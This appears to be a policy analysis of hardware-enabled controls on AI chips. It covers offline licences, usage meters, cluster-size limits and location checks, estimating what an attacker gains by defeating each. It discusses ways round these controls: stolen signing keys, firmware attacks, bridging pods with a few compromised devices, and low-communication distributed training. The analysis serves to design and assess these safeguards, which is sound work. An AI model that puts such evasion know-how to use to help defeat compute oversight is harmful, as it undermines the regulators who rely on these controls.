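Under a treaty, a government could finish a training run between two inspections, so evidence of tampering would deter it only if the penalty outweighed the lead it gained. Otherwise, inspectors would need to examine chips several times during a 100-day run, or monitor power readings continuously and visit within days of an alarm. If the treaty didn't allow such access, the meters would have to withstand tampering by a government's laboratories.

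## What does an attacker gain by running chips without a valid licence?

Defeating a licence check directly gives the attacker working compute, unlike faking a location or count. The amount of compute depends on which uses the licence forbids and whether the attacker has to repeat the attack on every chip.

### How a chip uses up its licence

CNAS and, at RAND, Kulp and colleagues both described offline licensing in January 2024. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the RAND version as a licence, a meter and a "throttling action" that limits the chip once the allowance is used up.

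Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, turned this into a design for chips that already exist. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number, an allowance in clock cycles and the regulator's signature. The example in the paper allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that is about a week of continuous use. The chip then works through these steps:

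1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence with the right chip ID, a valid signature, a sensible allowance and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter. Otherwise it requests a licence and refuses to compute.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 2.

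The chip needs no permanent internet connection. The owner of an isolated site could collect its chips' IDs, email them to the regulator and load the licences it sends back.

According to Ansari, a chip without a valid licence in the RAND version slows to 1% of its performance instead of stopping. This makes little difference to an attacker, since 10,000 chips at 1% do at most the work of 100 chips at full performance.

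| Part | What it prevents | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's signature | Owners writing their own licences | Unlimited licences |
| Chip ID | One licence serving many chips | Use of a whole stock of chips for the price of one licence |
| Record of used licences | An owner reusing an old licence | Indefinite use of any chip that once had a licence |
| Meter | Work going uncounted | More work from each licence |
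| Firmware check | Owners loading firmware without the licence rule | Unlimited use, with no licence at all |
| Stopping mechanism | Work continuing after the allowance has gone | Unlimited use after the first licence |

Some of these failures only extend a licence that the attacker already has. For example, if the meter counts a tenth of the work, a one-week licence lasts ten weeks, but a smuggler who has never had a licence gains nothing. A failure of the firmware check helps anyone who holds the chip. A designer worried about smugglers should therefore protect the firmware check before the meter, while one worried about licensed owners exceeding their allowance needs to protect both.

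### Licences for all work and licences for some work

Petrie's design switches the whole chip on or off, so an attacker who defeats it gains nearly the full value of using the chip, minus the value of any workaround.

A licence could instead forbid only some work, such as training, and allow the rest. An attacker who defeats this kind of licence already had a working chip, so they gain only the difference in value between the forbidden work and the best permitted work.

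The table below compares the two for three attackers, with invented values per chip per year. The figures for an all-use licence assume that the issuer has refused the attacker any licence, that the chip would otherwise run at 1%, and that no workaround is available.

| Attacker | Value of forbidden work | Value of best permitted work | Gain from defeating an all-use licence | Gain from defeating a workload licence |
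|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $20,000 | $17,000 | $19,800 | $3,000 |
| Military with little use for the permitted work | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,800 | $19,000 |
| Government seeking a secret lead | $100,000 | $17,000 | $99,000 | $83,000 |

The cloud company gains less than a sixth as much from defeating the workload licence, because it can earn almost as much by serving customers lawfully. The military gains nearly the same from either attack, because the permitted work can't replace the work it wants to do. But if it could rent its chips out for permitted work at $17,000 a year and spend the money on unrestricted computing elsewhere, its gain from defeating the workload licence would also fall to about $3,000.

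The government gains more from defeating the workload licence than the cloud company gains from defeating an all-use one. A regulator therefore can't assume that a narrow licence needs only light protection. The protection it needs depends on who wants to do the forbidden work and how badly they want to do it.

An attacker can also get around a workload licence, though not an all-use licence, by disguising forbidden work as permitted work. If the disguise doubled the computing needed, the government could get $50,000 of forbidden work from each chip without tampering, so its gain from defeating the licence would fall from $83,000 to $50,000. The cloud company wouldn't disguise forbidden work, since doing so would bring it only $10,000.

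No detailed design for a workload licence exists yet. Petrie chose a plain on/off rule partly to avoid having to tell workloads apart, and thought it would probably be simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put into some chips in 2021. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a 2025 paper also by Petrie, leaves licences that permit only approved workloads or particular model weights to future work. A simpler option, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, is to throttle only one capability, such as memory transfers. That would restrict all work that relies on the capability, including work the regulator doesn't object to.

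### Attacking every chip or attacking the issuer

At $5,000 per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips by tampering costs $50 million.

An attacker who obtains the regulator's private key can sign valid licences for every chip that accepts that key, without tampering with the chips and at almost no extra cost per chip. This is a class break, except that the weakness is in an office or a server rather than in the hardware. The attack leaves no physical traces because the chips work as designed. To detect it, an inspector would have to compare the licence numbers a chip has used with the regulator's records.

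A stolen licence-signing key would be worth more than any single smuggler could pay, because the thief could sell licences to all of them. Suppose the 140,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 had carried an all-use licence check, and each chip was worth $20,000 a year to its holder. Licences for all of them would have been worth up to $2.8 billion a year. The key therefore needs protection that matches the value of the whole fleet, while the protection on each chip only has to match the value of that chip.

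The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is nearly as dangerous. Anyone who holds it could produce firmware without the licence rule, and the chips would accept it as genuine. Petrie adds that an employee of the manufacturer could do the same. If the manufacturer unknowingly signs and releases flawed firmware, owners can keep using that version on any chip that hasn't received the fix, and smugglers have no reason to install it.

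*Embedded Off-Switches* suggests keeping the licence keys in specialised secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. Using different keys only helps if the issuer stores them separately, since a thief who can copy one key from shared storage can probably copy all 20.

The issuer can also divide its authority. Petrie proposes that each licence be signed by several regulators, or by some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence. But any four regulators could then stop lawful work by refusing to sign a licence or by losing their keys.

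If an attacker steals the private key used to sign licences, it may be impossible to secure chips already in use. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an update could replace it, but only on chips whose owners install the update. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so manufacturers can't misconfigure it and attackers can't overwrite it, but the issuer can't replace it either. A stolen signing key would presumably keep working for the life of the chip unless each licence also needed other signatures.

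An attacker can also obtain genuine licences by deceiving the issuer. A front company with a convincing application would receive licences for chips it has already sent elsewhere. To catch this, Petrie suggests unannounced inspections, after which the regulator could stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

### How long should a licence last?

Licences expire, so chips that disappear soon become useless unless someone tampers with them. If a chip is worth *v* a day, the issuer takes *t* days to stop renewing its licence, and each licence lasts *L* days, the attacker can get at most this much from the chip without any attack:

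*v*(*t* + *L*)

Suppose thieves take 1,000 chips, each worth $55 a day, or about $20,000 a year. If the owner reports the theft at once, *t* is zero. One-week licences would limit the thieves' gain to $385,000, while one-year licences would allow them about $20 million.

Smuggling differs from theft because the registered owner is often part of the scheme and keeps applying for licences. If the regulator takes six months to notice, the smugglers get about $10.4 million from the 1,000 chips if licences last a week, and $10.1 million if they last a day. Very short licences therefore defend well against theft, but against smuggling, how quickly the regulator notices matters more than licence length.

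A licence also covers a set amount of work rather than a period of time, so an unused licence doesn't expire. An owner who expects the regulator to cut it off could save licences and use them later. If it saved half of a year's supply, it could run all its chips for another six months. This matters most in an emergency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing among the tools for a worldwide halt to large training runs, but an owner with saved licences could finish a run after the halt had begun. Petrie suggests that regulators could require signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

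In Petrie's firmware design, switching a chip off erases the rest of the licence in use. A thief who unplugs a chip loses that remainder, but any unopened licences in the chip's memory still work. The rule is harder on lawful owners, who could lose most of a week's allowance in a power cut.

Memory also limits how short licences can be. The chip needs a tamper-resistant record of every licence it has used, and Petrie guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for it. If each licence uses one bit and the chip is used for five years, 100 bits would require licences of at least 18 days. With 20 bits, each licence would have to last three months, almost long enough for a large training run. The chip could avoid the problem by requesting fresh permission each time instead of keeping a record, but this would complicate the system.

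### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware version relies on a few security components, and a skilled physical attack on any one of them could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches* aims to remove that weakness with thousands of security blocks. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or passing data in the right direction, and disables that function when the block's own allowance reaches zero.

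To renew its licence, a block generates a random number and sends it to the issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer returns a licence valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a stolen chip loses any remaining allowance when the thief unplugs it. The chip stops when its allowance runs out, without needing a shutdown signal. The paper argues for this arrangement because a signal might never reach a chip that its holder has shielded and kept offline.

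Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need up to 400 million, or about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

The repetition is meant to make each chip expensive to unlock. The main threat the paper considers is a secret $1 billion project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip on average. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, this is $10 per block, or $20 if getting past half of them were enough. A smuggler who makes $20,000 a year from a chip would need five years to recover $100,000, so an attack at that price would make sense only for someone with a much more valuable use for the chip.

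Repeating the attack also raises the risk of ruining the chip. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting past each block, and one failure destroys the chip. With 1,000 blocks, about 37% of chips would survive. With 10,000 blocks, about one in 22,000 would.

These calculations assume that the attacker has to get past each block separately. If every block is a copy of the same circuit, an attacker could use one design flaw to defeat all of them, and someone with the issuer's private key could satisfy them all with genuine signatures. The paper therefore recommends mixing several designs on each chip, with different kinds of cryptography.

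Some blocks would share 10,000 secret random bits with the issuer instead of using cryptography, and each licence would have to contain 50 of those bits. Because every licence reveals part of the secret, these blocks would use monthly licences. After five years, about half of the bits would be known, and guessing a valid licence would still take about a year at one try per second. This design would protect against a mathematical breakthrough or a quantum computer that could forge ordinary signatures, but only while the issuer kept its copy of the secret safe.

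### What nobody has tested

*Embedded Off-Switches* estimates the size of a block from published circuits and reports no prototype. It acknowledges that fitting thousands of blocks into a chip's layout without slowing the chip could be complicated, and its area estimate leaves out that work. Auditors would have to confirm that no useful computation can bypass the blocks, and take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design.

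Licence renewals could be a problem for the most secure sites. The paper notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that the messages could carry secrets out. The messages contain random numbers, and the paper gives their size as about 10 kilobytes, but at the stated 128 bits per number, 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes per chip. A site with 100,000 chips would send 16 gigabytes of random-looking data at every renewal, which nobody could easily inspect.

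The firmware version has fewer unknowns but weaker protection. In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The design relies on security features implied by Nvidia's public description of the H100, which doesn't include the amount of free protected memory. Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design but hopes they would be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Nobody has published a test of this. If an attack cost $500 per chip rather than $50,000, the licence would barely slow a smuggler down.

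O'Gara and colleagues list more open questions, including whether existing start-up checks are suitable for protecting licences and how people might get around the throttling methods available on current chips. Petrie suggests having outsiders attack the system before anyone relies on it, and rewarding them for reporting flaws.

### Could the power to stop chips be abused?

US Representative Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill would be stricter than the Chip Security Act, which would help locate diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster had earlier told Reuters about planned rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence under export controls.

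Anyone who can refuse a licence can also stop lawful work. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators with too much control over chips could restrict innovation or personal freedoms. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, because many states would not accept another government being able to shut down their data centres.

The usual reply is to share the power, for example by requiring approval from most of a group of governments. Ansari points out that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Its designers would also have to decide what happens when the governments disagree. A deadlock would shut down lawful data centres if chips need majority approval to keep running, but it would let smuggled chips keep running if stopping them takes a majority vote.

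An attacker might also want to stop other people's chips rather than run its own. At $2 per chip-hour, disabling a million chips for a day would waste $48 million of computing, and a rival government might value the disruption at far more than that. Anyone who destroyed every copy of the licence keys would eventually disable all the chips that depend on them. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

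Electricity companies faced a similar choice with smart meters. Anderson and Fuloria noted in *On the security economics of electricity metering* that a utility wants to be able to disable any meter remotely to reduce theft, while a prudent government would be wary of that ability. As with chip licensing, the reason for having the switch was legitimate, but someone else could use it to do harm.

Nvidia made a related objection in 2025. While denying that its products had backdoors, it said there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). Offline licensing avoids part of this objection, because the issuer could publish the whole design and never needs a remote connection to the chip. But a flaw in a published design can still do harm, and customers would still depend on someone else's permission to use their chips.

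Licensing can also fail by accident. A broken connection could keep licences from arriving, and a faulty block could refuse a valid one. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore the connection, send licences by satellite or carry them in on a storage device. According to the paper, ordinary chip-testing methods should catch most faulty blocks.

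*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic because it also disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips by varying amounts instead. The paper mainly addresses dangerous AI models on lawful chips, but partial slowing could also soften the effect of losing a licence. The right speed for unlicensed chips is hard to choose. If they ran at 50% instead of 1%, a lawful owner who lost its licence by mistake would lose only half of its output, but a smuggler would get $10,000 a year from a $20,000 chip without attacking anything.

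A gradual slowdown would be a better compromise. A chip could keep its full speed for a week after its allowance ran out, then slow steadily to 1% over the next 30 days. This would give a lawful owner time to sort out the problem, and a smuggler would gain the equivalent of about three weeks at full speed, worth roughly $1,200 per chip. But the chip would have to remember how far it had slowed down, or a smuggler could restore its full speed by switching it off and on again.

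## What does an attacker gain by exceeding a cluster-size limit?

Defeating a cluster-size limit lets the attacker use more of its chips together to train a single model. The attacker may already hold those chips lawfully, and it gains no additional or faster ones. The benefit can be large or almost nothing, depending on how well the attacker could train the same model within the limit.

### Why training needs fast links

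The chips in a training run combine their updates at every step, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. No chip can start the next step until the others have finished, so one slow chip or link delays them all.

Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to divide the model as well as the data across chips. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe the main ways to do this.

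- *Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data. The groups combine their updates once per step.
- *Pipeline parallelism* gives each group some of the model's layers, and the groups pass intermediate results along the line.
- *Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside each layer, which produces the heaviest traffic.

Developers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, while links between servers carry tens of gigabytes. A limit on communication between pods does not slow tensor parallelism inside each pod. It slows pipeline and data parallelism, the two methods that best tolerate slower links.

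Even so, ordinary data parallelism is impractical over a slow connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), each exchange of updates would take about eight days. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take about 5,000 years.

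### Fixed pods and adjustable caps

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a **fixed pod**, the manufacturer or another authorised party assembles a set of chips that can communicate at high speed only with each other. Each chip's root of trust checks the connections, and the chips shut down if they detect new firmware or an added chip.

Pods with fixed membership are awkward to repair. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 128 chips would be interrupted roughly every 16 days. Some interruptions would require a replacement chip, so the pod needs a secure way to accept new members. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem.

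With an **adjustable cap**, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. It cannot connect to more than a set number of chips, and only a regulator or another trusted party can change that number. This suits owners whose permissions vary, but it gives attackers a reason to steal the authority to raise the cap. An attacker could use a forged authorisation to enlarge every cluster that accepts it, much as a stolen licence-signing key could unlock a whole fleet of chips.

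Encryption could enforce either design. If chips encrypt everything they send to each other, a chip without the right key can't read the data it receives, so whoever hands out the keys decides how large a cluster can be. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the host computer. O'Gara and colleagues think it would need similar circuits for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Manufacturers may add them anyway, because customers want to protect models from theft.

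In *Part II* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also require authenticated, confidential communication between devices. Their aim is broader than capping cluster size, since any rule about a job that runs on many chips depends on knowing which chips took part. They suggest modifying the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because an outside company might be able to do this without redesigning the accelerator.

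It is less clear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software can monitor the whole network, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it can resist cheap tampering. Network cards and switches are easier to harden but can monitor only the devices directly connected to them.

### What joining the pods is worth

An attacker who joins pods together can complete runs that no single pod could finish in useful time. At 35% of its top speed, a pod of 128 H100s would need about seven years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and more than 190 years to complete a run that occupies 100,000 H100s for 90 days.

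Each extra chip an attacker unlocks usually adds about the same value, but each extra pod joined to a cluster does not. Suppose an owner wants a model better than any it can download, and training one takes 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 100 days. The owner needs 79 pods, or about 10,000 chips. If it joins only 40 pods, its model will be no better than a free one and will add almost nothing, so most of the value comes from joining the last few pods.

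O'Gara and colleagues describe "scaling laws" under which a model's performance improves smoothly with compute, but its value can jump. A slightly better model can be far more valuable if it is the first to beat a rival's, or the first to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack reliably. The threshold for such a jump also rises as openly released models improve, so the same owner would probably need more pods to reach it next year.

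The owner's gain is the value of the large model minus what the pods would have earned separately. At the $17,000 per chip per year assumed earlier for permitted work, 79 pods would earn about $47 million in 100 days. If the large model is worth $500 million, joining the pods gains the owner about $450 million. This assumes that the owner has no other way to train the model, an assumption that recent research has made much less safe.

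### How few devices might be enough

With data parallelism, most traffic stays inside each pod, and only the combined updates have to travel between pods. O'Gara and colleagues therefore think a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between pods, whereas an attacker may have to defeat a licence check on every chip.

If one device per pod were enough, the owner of 79 pods would need to compromise only 79 devices instead of about 10,000. For the same run, that number would fall from about 630 with pods of 16 chips to ten with pods of 1,024. Larger pods are more convenient for lawful owners, but each device in them needs more protection.

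One device could carry the traffic if the pods exchanged updates infrequently enough. The two terabytes of updates from a trillion-parameter model take 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit connection, a standard speed in modern data centres. That delay is far too long if the chips combine results several times a second, but it would hardly matter if the pods exchanged updates every 20 minutes. Methods that reduce communication therefore reduce the number of devices an attacker must compromise, and if those methods improve enough, the attacker won't need to compromise any.

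The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it against a working limit. A bridge would also handle much more outside traffic than its neighbours, which might reveal it to anyone monitoring the network.

If the argument is right, a designer who enforces the limit on the chips has to give every chip the protection a bridge would need, because the attacker chooses which chips to attack. Enforcing the limit in a few heavily protected devices at the edge of each pod could be cheaper, but the pod would then need a seal to stop anyone from connecting its chips to the outside by another route.

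### Training with little communication

Most recent methods build on DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication training"), introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the others the total change. The sites average these changes, update their copies, and start again. If they do this every 100 steps, they communicate a hundredth as often as they would by doing it every step.

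Sites can also send less data in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sends only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each. It records what it left out and adds this to later rounds. This makes each exchange 146 times smaller.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a training method in which sites don't have to wait for each other. A central program collects whatever updates have arrived and continues without the rest. This also lets one run combine fast and slow chips. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, the method kept the hardware doing useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can adjust to failures.

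Avraham and colleagues instead divided the model itself among volunteers, most of whom used consumer GPUs, so no participant ever held the whole model. They compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection between sites | Efficiency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, an earlier DiLoCo run | 10 billion | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Internet | Chips computing 82% of the time |
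| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20, with 8 B200s each | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors over 40 days | Internet | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | Up to 9 billion | 8 groups of chips | About a hundredth of the usual bandwidth | Similar test results to ordinary training |

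Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It says data centres could get that speed from existing internet links.

The percentages in the table measure different things. Lidin and colleagues' 94.5% means that their chips spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds of communication. It doesn't measure how much the model learned from each operation, which averaging separate copies can reduce. Their model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 70B did better on several other tests. The two models also used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed training.

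These runs are small by frontier standards. The 72-billion-parameter model took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the 100,000-chip run. It was trained on about 160 B200s, which together have the computing power of fewer than 400 H100s, or about three 128-chip pods. Training on 100,000 H100s would require linking 781 pods, far more than the 20 sites in this experiment.

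### How slow the outside connection would have to be

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models distributed training at larger scales. A hypothetical developer spreads its hardware over sites that each have the computing power of at most 16 H100s, connects them at 100 Mbps, and trains for up to two years. It could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10<sup>25</sup> with $31 million, and 10<sup>26</sup> with $3.8 billion.

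A training run can pass a legal threshold without producing the kind of model the threshold is meant to catch. Small sites have little memory, so the developer has to train a fairly small model for much longer than is efficient. After adjusting for this, Rahman finds that the 10<sup>26</sup> run would be only as good as a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in one cluster. A pod of 128 H100s has eight times as much memory as a site with 16, so this problem would affect a pod owner less than Rahman's developer.

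Rahman writes that fixed pods would block the communication that DiLoCo needs. O'Gara and colleagues are less confident, and expect better decentralised methods to weaken cluster limits more than they weaken licensing or location checks. The disagreement probably depends on how slow a pod's outside connection is. Rahman's estimates for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP show how much that speed matters.

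| Connection at each site | Cheapest hardware for the run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Mbps | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbps | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbps | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbps | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbps | $2.79 billion |

A limit of 100 Mbps would therefore barely hinder a determined developer, while 10 Mbps would make the run about 90 times as expensive. The 10 Mbps run would also produce a better model, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect. Rahman considers bandwidth caps a poor countermeasure, but is referring to caps on internet service, which an evader could escape by buying a faster connection. A faster connection would not remove a cap built into the chip.

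Even 10 Mbps might not be slow enough. With Lidin and colleagues' compression, each update to a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 gigabytes and take six hours to send at that speed. In that time, a pod of 128 H100s would complete roughly 400 training steps at the batch size Lidin and colleagues used. The original DiLoCo experiments lost little performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges, according to Epoch AI. But those experiments joined far fewer sites, and Rahman's model predicts heavy losses when many sites exchange updates rarely. That model relies on experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, so a regulator choosing a limit today would have to guess.

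### Inference and reinforcement learning under the cap

Even a very low bandwidth limit would not obstruct inference, because only answers leave the pod. If every chip produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, a pod of 128 chips would send out about 4 Mbps. Images and video would need more.

Loading a two-terabyte model at 10 Mbps would take over 18 days, so a sensible design would let data in quickly and restrict only what goes out. Training across pods would still be slow, because every pod has to send its updates to the others.

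This arrangement would also leave most of reinforcement learning unrestricted, because the pods that generate attempts send out only text. These pods don't need the latest copy of the model either. Epoch AI explains that developers often generate attempts with a version two to five updates old, so the chips can keep working while the next version arrives. In INTELLECT-2, over 800 sites helped train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

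At the same ratio, one pod of 128 chips could update a model while four other pods generated its attempts, so a 128-chip limit would in practice allow a run on 640 chips. If generation took a larger share of the compute, that number would be higher.

Making the pods smaller would eventually hurt inference as well. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter fills the memory of 25 H100s, so a pod of 16 couldn't run it without compression.

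### Does the limit still bind?

The rapid growth of training over the internet supports the view that cluster limits are losing their value. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training could let developers build dangerous models on clusters each small enough to be permitted. It suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making the permitted clusters smaller, though smaller limits would require more intrusive tracking. Rahman estimates that a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes per site would make an evader use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10<sup>25</sup> run by roughly half.

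Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible. Internet training runs in late 2025 were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier ones, and Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects that volunteers and small companies won't be able to assemble enough chips. That obstacle doesn't apply to an owner with hundreds of lawful pods, who already has the chips.

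Leading developers' plans to build dense clusters are also fairly weak evidence that large training runs need them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a feasible training run spread over a dozen sites, but predicts that companies will build multi-gigawatt data centres first. This suggests that dense clusters are cheaper. A developer forbidden to build one might pay more to train across many sites.

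That loss is still considerable. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending this pattern to 781 pods gives a factor of about 3.7, so the 90-day run would take 11 months. Rahman's model gives a larger loss in one comparable case, where 625 small sites reach only 15% efficiency. At that efficiency, the run would take more than a year and a half.

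The delay matters more the faster other developers progress. Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is a mistake, because a run started later with better hardware and methods would overtake it. A developer who took 11 months could easily end up with a model worse than one it could download. When progress is fast, splitting the run is therefore a poor substitute for using a dense cluster, and an attacker who defeated the limit would gain nearly the full value of the run.

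A strict treaty would change this. Rahman's two-year runs assume an agreement that slows hardware and software progress by more than 75%, so that a model finished late is still worth having. A government could then split its run across pods, wait, and get most of what it wanted without tampering with anything. The limit would prevent little, so defeating it would gain the government little, unless the connections between pods were slow enough to stop the split run.

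## Does defeating one function defeat the others?

Standalone gains are defined as if the four functions were separate, but on a real chip they may share parts, because that is the cheapest way to build them. An attacker who defeats a shared part could then defeat several functions at once.

### One device key and one firmware check

Three of the functions need a chip to prove its identity. It signs its replies to location servers and its usage counts, and it identifies itself to other chips before exchanging data with them. A single device key could do all three, so anyone who copied that key could report a false location, sign false usage counts, and pass off another chip as the original when joining a cluster.

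Stealing the device key doesn't unlock the chip, because licences rely on the issuer's key. But the licence rule, like the other three functions, usually depends on the chip's start-up check on its firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that this check is harder to get around than software protections but does not fully resist physical attacks. Unapproved firmware could ignore the licence rule, undercount the chip's work and connect the chip to any number of others. It might also use the device key to sign false reports, even if the attacker never learned the key.

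Sharing changes the calculation for the smuggler in the earlier example. Defeating the licence check alone gained 20, defeating the cluster-size limit alone gained nothing, and defeating both gained 90. Suppose separate attacks on the two cost 50 and 60. Neither attack is worth its cost on its own, and together they cost 110, which is more than the 90 gained, so the smuggler attempts neither.

Now suppose that both functions rely on one firmware check that costs 80 to defeat. The check is stronger than either separate protection, but the attack is now profitable because it gains 90. A designer who ranked the functions separately would have found that the largest gain was 20 and considered a cost of 80 more than enough. For a shared part, the gain to compare with the cost of attack is *V*(*D*) − *V*(∅), where *D* is the set of functions that depend on that part.

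### How the functions rely on each other

Functions built from separate parts can still depend on each other through the rules that connect them.

**Licensing can depend on metering.** If a licence covers a set amount of work, a meter that undercounts makes it last longer. Renewal can also depend on usage records. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only once auditors have evidence that earlier use followed the rules, in which case false records would bring genuine licences. An owner might also report too much work, to claim that it had used up licences it was saving for later. A licence that expires on a set date avoids these problems but requires a secure clock on the chip.

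**Licensing can depend on location.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that restrict themselves unless they can confirm they are in a permitted area. Faking a location could then be worth as much as defeating an all-use licence, or $19,800 per chip per year in the earlier example.

To keep its identity private, the chip could time a landmark server's replies itself. The check would then depend on the chip's clock and firmware, and on the landmark's key instead of the device key. Anyone who obtained a landmark's key could presumably keep a smuggled data centre running without tampering with any of its chips.

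A limit on cluster size depends on each chip having its own genuine identity, because the limit is enforced by counting identities. If several chips could use one identity, a cluster that appears to have 128 approved devices might contain far more chips.

Petrie and Aarne describe how devices could form an encrypted cluster. The owner declares which devices will send data to which. Each device looks up its partners' public keys, creates a session key to encrypt what it sends, and gives that key only to approved partners. Each sender uses one session key for all its partners, so if all 128 devices in a pod exchange data, they need 128 session keys instead of one for each of 8,128 pairs. However, a compromised device could read or forge messages from every sender whose key it holds. Senders could expose forgeries by occasionally signing a summary of their past messages with their own private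 keys.

**Metering can depend on the cluster-size limit.** In the same design, each device sends a record of past computation along with its results, so the count follows a model from chip to chip. A compromised device linking two pods could pass on the results without the full record. If the owner in the earlier example did this while spreading a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP over 79 pods, each pod's record might show only 3.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. If one compromised device per pod were enough, 79 devices could defeat both the limit and the meter, whereas hiding the same run by falsifying each chip's own count took 6,700 chips.

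The regulator might still notice 79 similar runs happening at once. Petrie and colleagues suggest looking for this pattern when developers may be splitting one system into several models.

**When a licence lapses, the cluster-size limit may have to restrict the chip instead.** Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip without a current licence could fall back on a basic set of rules instead of stopping. These rules might let it do any work in a small cluster, which would protect lawful owners from an issuer that abused its power.

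This would reverse the smuggler's priorities. The chips could already run in small pods, which is worth 30, so defeating only the licence check would gain nothing. Defeating only the cluster-size limit would raise the value to 100 and might require compromising only a few devices. It would also be hard to make owners install fixes to the basic rules, so a flaw in the limit could remain useful for the life of the chip.

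| What the attacker defeats | What can fall with it | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Location replies, usage counts and cluster identities signed with it | Licence check |
| Firmware check | All four functions, if firmware carries them out | Checks in fixed circuits or on a separate processor |
| Usage meter | Licences that allow a set amount of work, or that depend on usage records | Location check and cluster-size limit |
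| Location check | Licences that depend on proof of location | Usage meter and cluster-size limit |
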